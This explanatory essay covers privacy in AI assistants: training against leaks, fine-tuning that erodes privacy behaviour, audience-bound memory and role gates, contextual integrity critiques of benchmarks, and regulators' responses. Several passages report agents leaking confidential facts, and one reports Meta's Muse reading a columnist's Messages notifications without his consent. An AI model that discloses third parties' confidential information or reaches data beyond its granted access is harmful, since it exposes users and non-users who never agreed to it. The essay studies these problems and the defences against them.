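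Both methods learn from synthetic examples that list the allowed and forbidden facts in advance. Tamber and colleagues instead collected human judgements in a dataset called PrivacyAlign. Its 599 annotators compared pairs of agent responses, marked what each one leaked or left out, and explained why. During training, a judge model uses these comments to compare answers to the same request from the model being trained. Its verdict may differ from the annotators', since they sometimes miss things.

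Trained this way, the small model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B leaked in 28.6% of its answers, down from 56.1%, and its rate of omitting needed information barely changed. CI-RL reduced leaks to 38.3% but increased omissions from 53.4% to 61.5%. The human comments seem to have helped the model choose what to leave out, whereas CI-RL seems to have worked partly by making it say less. Only about a third of the answers from the model trained with comments avoided both leaks and omissions. GPT-5.5 managed 63% without this training, on scenarios that Tamber and colleagues had selected because other models leaked in them.

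The human judgements have limits too. Any two annotators agreed 78% of the time about whether a response leaked information. They were less reliable about omissions, partly because they saw only the two responses and not the emails and files the responses were based on.

### How ordinary training can undo it

Developers who train an assistant to be more helpful may accidentally undo its privacy protections. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing models (trained them further) on 3,000 examples of office assistance. In one version, the assistant looked through whatever emails and files seemed relevant, without asking. In the other, it did the same work but asked permission first. Neither version contained a privacy violation.

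The models that had learned to ask lost less than 1.5% of their original accuracy on privacy questions from PrivacyLens. The proactive ones lost 70% of theirs on average, and GPT-4o-mini lost 98%. In absolute terms, models that had chosen the right option about 90% of the time now chose it 6% to 12% of the time.

Less contrived training data had smaller but still considerable effects. Training on empathetic conversations and customer-support chats lowered accuracy by between 17% and 24%, while school mathematics problems hardly affected it. Training on computer code that printed its internal variables lowered accuracy by about 20%, perhaps because the models learned to treat any information they could access as suitable to display. A developer could easily miss these effects, since the empathy and support training changed scores on a standard test of harmful behaviour by 2% at most.

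The damage is partly avoidable. When Goel and colleagues removed the tenth of the empathetic conversations that pushed the model furthest from its privacy-preserving behaviour, GPT-4o-mini's loss shrank from 24% to 15%. The models were fairly old by late 2026, and in the PrivacyLens test they chose an answer rather than writing a message. The study also came before SelfCI and PrivacyAlign, so it didn't test whether habits learned through those methods would survive better. But companies selling agents have a strong incentive to train them to act without asking, and that kind of training did the most harm in the study.

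### Rules outside the model

A model can't reveal a fact it never receives. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies this idea to persistent memory. Each memory carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it, its audience. The memory may enter the model's context only if everyone in the current conversation is on that list, or

*V* ⊆ *Aud*(*m*),

where *V* is the set of people now present and *Aud*(*m*) is the audience of memory *m*. Something the user said in a group with Alice and Bob can therefore come up later when the user talks to Bob alone. Something the user told only Alice cannot. If the system can't tell who is present, it admits only public memories.

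*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) later extended the rule to summaries. A summary that draws on several memories goes only to people who were in the audience of every one of them, unless the system can keep the parts separate. The user can also explicitly widen a memory's audience. In tests on 10,000 synthetic histories, none of the system's 200,000 assembled contexts contained a forbidden memory. Ordinary retrieval, which picks memories by relevance alone, included forbidden memories in 82% of its contexts. The rule itself rules out forbidden memories, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies it correctly. If the system mistakes one person for another, it still gives them the memories that the other person is allowed to see.

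The rule made permitted memories easier to find. With it, the system retrieved 97% of the permitted evidence among its first five results, compared with 67% for ordinary retrieval, because memories about other people no longer took up those places. But the rule can also block information unnecessarily. If Alice and Bob have each heard separately about the user's new job, the rule still keeps it out of a conversation with both of them. Liu accepts this overblocking because letting the system infer who already knows what would bring back the risk of leaks.

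An audience covers only one of the five parameters, the recipient. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) covers more of them in a system for an organisation's internal documents. Each document is labelled with its sensitivity and the roles that may read it, such as doctor or HR manager. For personal records, the reader must also have an approved relationship with the person the record is about, so a doctor can't open the file of another doctor's patient. A simple program, the gate, checks all this before anything reaches the model.

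The gate followed its written policy for all 2,520 combinations of reader and document in an invented clinic. But the documents have to be labelled first, and when Thornton and colleagues gave that job to language models, the models judged sensitivity correctly for 78% to 86% of documents but reproduced the exact list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. The resulting policies wrongly allowed access in 9 to 64 of the 2,520 combinations and wrongly refused it in 26 to 100. Labelling the same documents five times changed as many as 124 decisions.

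One person's labels served as the correct answers, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. That wouldn't explain the instability, since each model's own answers were inconsistent. Thornton and colleagues argue that a document's text shows how sensitive it is but doesn't determine who should read it. They recommend that a model draft the descriptive parts of a label and that an accountable person approve the list of readers, though they have not yet tested this.

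### One diagnosis, three requests

Suppose a user has privately told an assistant that they have epilepsy, and the assistant now handles the user's messages. Suppose also that a gate like Thornton and colleagues' allows health facts to reach the user's doctors but not the user's employer. The assistant then receives three requests.

| Request | Audience-bound memory | Gate based on roles |
|---|---|---|
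| The user's neurologist asks for current diagnoses before an appointment | Blocks, unless the user has granted access | Permits |
| The user's manager asks why the user missed work on Tuesday | Blocks | Blocks |
| The HR department asks for the medical reason behind the user's own request to stop working nights | Blocks | Blocks |

The gate handles the neurologist's routine request well, but the audience rule blocks it because the neurologist wasn't there when the user mentioned the epilepsy. The rule relies on who was present, which is a good guide to who already knows something but a poorer one to who should know it.

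Fixed rules work best in the manager's case because the gate ignores the wording of a request. The manager can't get the diagnosis by claiming there is an emergency.

The same feature becomes a weakness with the HR department. The user wants something from the employer and may have to disclose something to get it. The right reply could be the diagnosis, a doctor's note that recommends day shifts without giving a reason, or nothing until the user has decided. The choice depends on the purpose of the request, local law and what the user would accept, but the gate uses none of this information.

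Someone could add a rule that HR may receive health facts when an employee has asked for an adjustment at work. Something would then have to decide whether a particular message really concerns such an adjustment, and a dishonest manager could write one that appears to. This takes the kind of judgement the gate was meant to avoid. A model could make the decision, but models are unreliable here too. When Thornton and colleagues gave seven model configurations 214 cases based on court decisions under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, the most accurate one still allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited.

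A sensible combination would use fixed rules for the doctor and the manager, and send the HR request to the user with a draft from something like PrivacyFlow. Someone would still have to write the rules, which is a bigger job for one person with thousands of memories than for a clinic with a records department.

### Enclaves and differential privacy

The privacy technologies that companies advertise most prominently address different risks. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. In 2025 Meta introduced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google introduced Private AI Compute for features on its Pixel phones. All three send the request to hardware-protected servers designed so that the company's own staff can't read it. This protection, called input privacy, matters a great deal for an assistant that reads someone's whole inbox.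 But an assistant running on such a server still writes messages to other people, as Muse did for Robb, and input privacy doesn't limit what those messages reveal.

Differential privacy, the standard defence for output privacy, has an exact definition. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, a training procedure *M* must satisfy:

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

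Here *S* is any set of possible results, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model trained entirely in this way. Google said its abilities were roughly level with those of ordinary models from five years earlier, which helps explain why the technique is not standard for the models behind assistants. The guarantee also covers only the training data, so it doesn't protect a diagnosis that the assistant reads from its memory while writing an email.

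A developer could instead add noise to the user's facts themselves, a technique called local differential privacy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues rejected this for assistants because it adds the same noise in every context. *It Takes Two* similarly contrasts differential privacy, which requires a system to be insensitive to every individual record, with contextual integrity, which requires it to ignore some facts and use others depending on the task. For example, a doctor who asks about the user's epilepsy medication needs the exact dose, but the manager shouldn't get even an approximate one.

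## Whose norms should the assistant follow, and who decides?

The main possible sources of an assistant's privacy norms are the user's instructions, the law, surveyed opinion and the norms of the social context. They lead to the same decision about most messages but tend to conflict over information about people other than the user, which makes up much of any ordinary inbox.

Suppose Maya connects an assistant to her email. In one message, her friend Tom says he is taking medication for depression and asks her to keep it to herself. The assistant reads the message. A week later another friend, Jo, asks why Tom dropped out of a hiking trip, and the assistant writes a reply. This involves two information flows, one from Tom's message into the assistant and one from the assistant to Jo.

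### Four candidates and one inbox

Following Maya's instructions works fairly well for facts about Maya, since the assistant can ask her when it is unsure. But she can't give permission on Tom's behalf. AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a guide for users from Spain's data protection agency, warns that authorising an agent doesn't entitle anyone to use other people's information however they like. Maya can also give careless instructions. If she once told the assistant to answer her friends' questions fully, obeying her would expose Tom's information.

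Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects Tom whether or not Maya thinks of him, because it gives rights to the data subject, who need not be the customer. It exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household purposes but still covers the companies that supply the tools, so it restricts the assistant's provider much more than it restricts Maya. If she told Jo about the depression over coffee, Tom would have a serious grievance but almost certainly no claim under the GDPR.

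A survey would probably find that nearly everyone opposes telling Jo. Opinions about the reading would be harder to interpret, because people get used to things they can't avoid. Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty interviewed 19 American high school students about educational software, and most were comfortable with how it handled their academic data. But schools often require the software, so some of that comfort may reflect compliance rather than approval.

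The norms of friendship are the clearest guide to the reply to Jo. Tom spoke in confidence, so neither Maya nor anything writing for her should pass on what he said. These norms are less helpful on whether the assistant should have read Tom's message. People have long accepted that a friend's email provider stores and filters their messages, but an assistant that remembers a message for months and acts on it is new. Of the four candidates, only a careless instruction would lead to the wrong reply to Jo, but none settles whether the assistant should have read the message at all.

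### The charge against the benchmarks

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers working on language models often invoke contextual integrity while measuring something else. They reduce the theory to four tenets:

1. Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.
2. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the informational norms of its context.
3. Describing a flow takes all five parameters, and leaving one out makes the analysis inconclusive.
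4. A further procedure, the contextual integrity heuristic, tests whether the norms are ethically legitimate.

The fourth tenet is needed because norms change and some of them are bad. An analyst first describes the flow, identifies the established norm and checks whether the flow breaks it. A new practice that breaks the norm may still be better than the old one, so the analyst compares the two at three levels. The first covers people's interests: who gains, who loses and what harm might follow. The second covers the values of the wider society, such as fairness, democracy and the rule of law. The third covers the purposes and values of the context itself, such as healing in medicine.

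At the first level, the assistant in Maya's inbox saves her time and gains the provider a customer, while Tom takes on a risk for little in return. At the second level, it seems unfair that people who avoid assistants should lose confidential correspondence because of their friends' choices. The third level could go either way, because an assistant that reminds Maya to check on Tom helps the friendship, but the friendship suffers if Tom stops writing about anything serious. The procedure has no formula for adding these up, so two careful analysts could disagree, but it helps identify what would change the verdict, such as whether the provider keeps Tom's words or reuses them.

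Shvartzshnaider and Duddu checked nine works against the tenets. All nine failed the second and fourth, eight failed the first, and two failed the third. None even mentioned the heuristic. In place of appropriate flow, they had substituted one of three other ideas:

- **Secrecy.** The benchmark ConfAIde framed its task partly as telling private information from public, which is the division that Nissenbaum's theory rejects.
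- **Data minimisation.** AirGapAgent restricts the assistant to facts relevant to the task. A flow can be minimal and still inappropriate, however, or generous and perfectly fine.
- **Legal compliance.** GoldCoin and Privacy Checklist test models against statutes such as HIPAA. But taking a stranger's photograph on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy.

Some works relied on people's opinions instead, as the form-filling study did with its eight raters. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that a preference is not a norm. For example, American doctors must report certain diseases to the authorities. Patients may find this inappropriate, but it serves public health. Even a norm that most people accept may reflect what Nissenbaum calls "the oppressive victories of some interests over others".

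They also object to how the works use the word "context". For most of them it means a task or a setting, such as making a booking. In the theory it means a whole sphere of social life with its own roles, activities, norms and values. Without those values, the third level of the heuristic has nothing to work with. (A more practical complaint is that models' judgements can shift when someone rewords a question or reorders the possible answers. None of the nine works controlled for the order.)

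Shvartzshnaider and Duddu don't think this makes the earlier work useless. They accept that researchers may borrow parts of the theory, as long as those researchers don't claim to preserve privacy as the theory defines it.

### What the benchmarks can say in return

The best reply is that benchmarks need many labels and count only clear violations. *CIMemories* has thousands of labels, too many for an ethical inquiry into each, and it leaves out ambiguous cases. A model that sends a benefits coordinator the case number of an employee's divorce has failed under any plausible account of the norms.

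This defence supports using leakage rates as evidence that assistants make obvious mistakes, but it gives weaker support to the claim that an assistant with a low leakage rate preserves contextual integrity. Assistants most need guidance in the ambiguous cases, which make up over a third of the facts in a typical *CIMemories* task. Agreement among raters, or among three roles played by one model, may also come from a shared bias.

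The benchmarks also mostly start after the assistant has obtained the data. In Maya's case, they would test the reply to Jo but not whether the assistant should have read Tom's message. More labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because the disputed flow happens before the steps the benchmarks score.

### When no norm exists yet

Researchers who use contextual integrity met at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in June 2026. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) describes an opening panel discussion of AI agents with Nissenbaum, Shvartzshnaider and Noah Apthorpe of Colgate University. One theme was that the word "agent" can hide who is acting, whose interests the system serves and where the data goes. Agents also complicate the usual understanding of senders and recipients.

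In Maya's case, it isn't obvious who received Tom's email. If the assistant is only Maya's tool, she received it, and little has changed. If the assistant is a separate actor, Tom's email has a reader he didn't choose. If the recipient is the company running the assistant, a message between friends has moved into a commercial setting, where different norms apply. Participants at the symposium didn't settle the question, but they pointed to research on liability, default settings and the delegation of tasks.

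A later session raised the related difficulty that, while people are still negotiating a norm, it is hard to tell whether contextual integrity describes existing norms or prescribes what they should be. The heuristic is meant to prescribe, but someone has to apply it. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest deliberation among groups such as academic researchers, government representatives and industry professionals, an illustrative list that doesn't include Maya or Tom.

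Companies can influence the norms while others are still deliberating. Apthorpe uses the term "context gaming" for cases where an organisation shapes what its users expect, perhaps through misleading design, so that a questionable information flow seems normal. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes the agents as "an extension of you". People who accepted this description would be more likely to think that Tom's email had reached only Maya, though the phrase may be harmless marketing.

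Apthorpe proposes using data minimisation alongside contextual integrity. The test for minimisation is whether data is necessary for a stated purpose, regardless of what people have come to expect. This test has a loophole too, because a company can define the purpose broadly. OpenAI, for example, describes dots as "built to handle everything". But the two tests have different weaknesses, so each can catch abuses that the other misses. This doesn't conflict with Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, who criticise using minimisation to replace contextual integrity.

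Even a settled norm may not suit everyone it affects. Trask and colleagues worried in 2024 that norms differ for marginalised people and within families. In many offices, for example, mentioning a colleague's partner is ordinary small talk, but it could endanger a gay colleague whose relatives don't know. An assistant that followed the majority's norm would do the most harm to someone whose answers barely affect a survey's results.

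Within families, it may not be clear who the user is. At the symposium, Lili Dudas and colleagues presented work on young people who use ChatGPT, including cases from Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia where cost and practical constraints pushed people into sharing accounts. They describe these as "impossible choices", because avoiding the privacy risk may mean giving up the tool. If a daughter asks about contraception on a shared account and her father later asks what she has been discussing, the rule "follow the user's instructions" doesn't settle whether the assistant should tell him.

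### Can the assistant itself intrude?

So far the harm to Tom has come from what other people might learn. It is less clear whether the assistant's reading could diminish his privacy if no human saw the result. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of access. Weak access is merely acquiring personal information, as a security camera does, while strong access requires another subject to perceive or understand it.

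The distinction matters because privacy is valuable partly for how it affects the way others see us. Tom may not want anyone else to think of him as depressed, even if they would never act on it. A camera can't think of him that way. Weak access can still lead to harm, for example if software uses the information to reject his mortgage application, but that harm comes from how the information is used.

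On one view, understanding the meaning of information is enough for strong access to it, and Register and colleagues think AI agents might meet that condition relatively soon. Another view requires conscious experience, which they consider less likely in the near future but not impossible. An assistant that can infer from a calendar and a pharmacy receipt that someone is ill already does something close to interpreting a person, so the worry is hard to dismiss on the first view.

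If assistants have only weak access, they might even protect privacy. People could get medical or psychological advice without another person learning their secrets, as long as the provider kept the records secure. Two assistants could also arrange a meeting without telling either user why the other was busy.

Contextual integrity can be applied to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent is conscious. Register and colleagues point out that an AI agent may be a new kind of recipient, with different abilities and a different role from the people it replaces. A patient may confide in a therapist partly because the therapist can empathise, so confiding in a machine that lacks empathy may depart from the norm. Similarly, Tom wrote to a friend who would care about the news, and he can object to a different reader whether or not it is conscious.

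### Permission in practice

For now, users make most of these decisions on a settings screen. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for dots has a section titled "You're always in control". According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users choose which apps to connect, define what the agent may do on its own, and can set custom rules. A separate check also takes place before a dot acts.

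OpenAI had made the same promise about its earlier ChatGPT agent. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* objected that the company ultimately left the trade-offs to the user, who had to decide what to give the agent. By default, OpenAI could train its models on data from ordinary accounts. The campaign group argued that the company should do so only if people opt in. It also asked what happens to the data of a user's family or employer, a question that a control panel for one user can't settle. These criticisms predate dots, so they don't show that its newer controls are inadequate.

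The main weakness of permission is that people give it once and the agent uses it many times, as Matt Robb found with Muse. In October 2026, Spain's data protection agency urged people not to grant permanent authorisations to AI agents (Europa Press, *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA*, 2026). In its guide, the agency makes an exception for authorisations that are really necessary and whose scope the user understands. It also warns against accepting every request out of fatigue, and notes that limits written into an instruction influence an agent but don't replace actual permissions. This advice is sensible but demanding for people who bought an assistant to save time.

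Withdrawing permission is harder than giving it. Switching off memory sharing doesn't clear what a dot already holds. Users can ask OpenAI to delete or correct personal information, but Grantham-Philips reports that their rights vary with where they live. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told her that an agent connected to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. According to the Spanish guide, deleting a chat, deleting a memory and disconnecting an app have different effects.

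A user and a company may also disagree about whether the user gave permission at all. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone called the integration "entirely opt-in" and said users had to enable both full disk access and a Messages connector. Aten said he had enabled neither.

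On 2 October, after Aten's report, Apple announced new controls for its Mac operating system. It said agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding", though it named no developer. Unlike an agent's own settings, controls in the operating system can block access even if the agent has misunderstood its permissions. But they also give Apple more say over what other companies' agents can do, and they still depend on the choices of the Mac's owner, so Tom gets no prompt about his messages on Maya's computer.

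### What the law requires

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, said in a January 2026 report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for complying with data protection law when the systems they develop or deploy act more independently. The risks it lists include purposes for using data that are so broad they cover almost anything, agents that process more personal information than a task needs, and personal assistants that concentrate a lot of information in one place.

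The ICO's report shows how the regulator interprets existing rules, though it isn't formal guidance, as Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out. The ICO says companies should define a purpose for each stage of processing and should not collect personal information just because it might be useful later. It recommends letting users choose which tools and databases an agent can reach, and suggests requiring human approval before the agent accesses personal information. It also doubts that leaving governance to end users will always work, which puts more of the burden on suppliers.

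The law requires companies to identify themselves to users and explain how and why they use personal data and what rights people have. Those rights include seeing the data and having errors corrected. If an agent makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected must be able to contest it and get meaningful human intervention.

Non-users have the same rights over data about themselves, but those rights are harder for them to use. Tom's depression is "special category" data, which includes health information and gets extra protection. Companies often rely on explicit consent to process such data, and the ICO warns that this works only if people have a genuine choice. Tom has had no choice, and Maya can't consent for him. A company would need another legal basis. If it has no valid basis, the ICO suggests technical measures that restrict the system's ability to use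 or infer such facts.

The firmest position so far comes from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, says that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents. The regulator told them that this would breach the GDPR and intrude on both users and non-users, and the companies committed not to do it. Several also made commitments about not training on special category data, though talks on that continue.

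That protects Tom's message only from reuse in training. The Irish regulator and its European counterparts are still assessing other issues with agents. Minssen argues in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* that open-ended agents fundamentally challenge laws built on consent and purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose should not be used for another. Tom could ask Maya's provider what it holds about him, but only if he knew that she uses an assistant. The Irish regulator thinks most people in his position are likely not to know.
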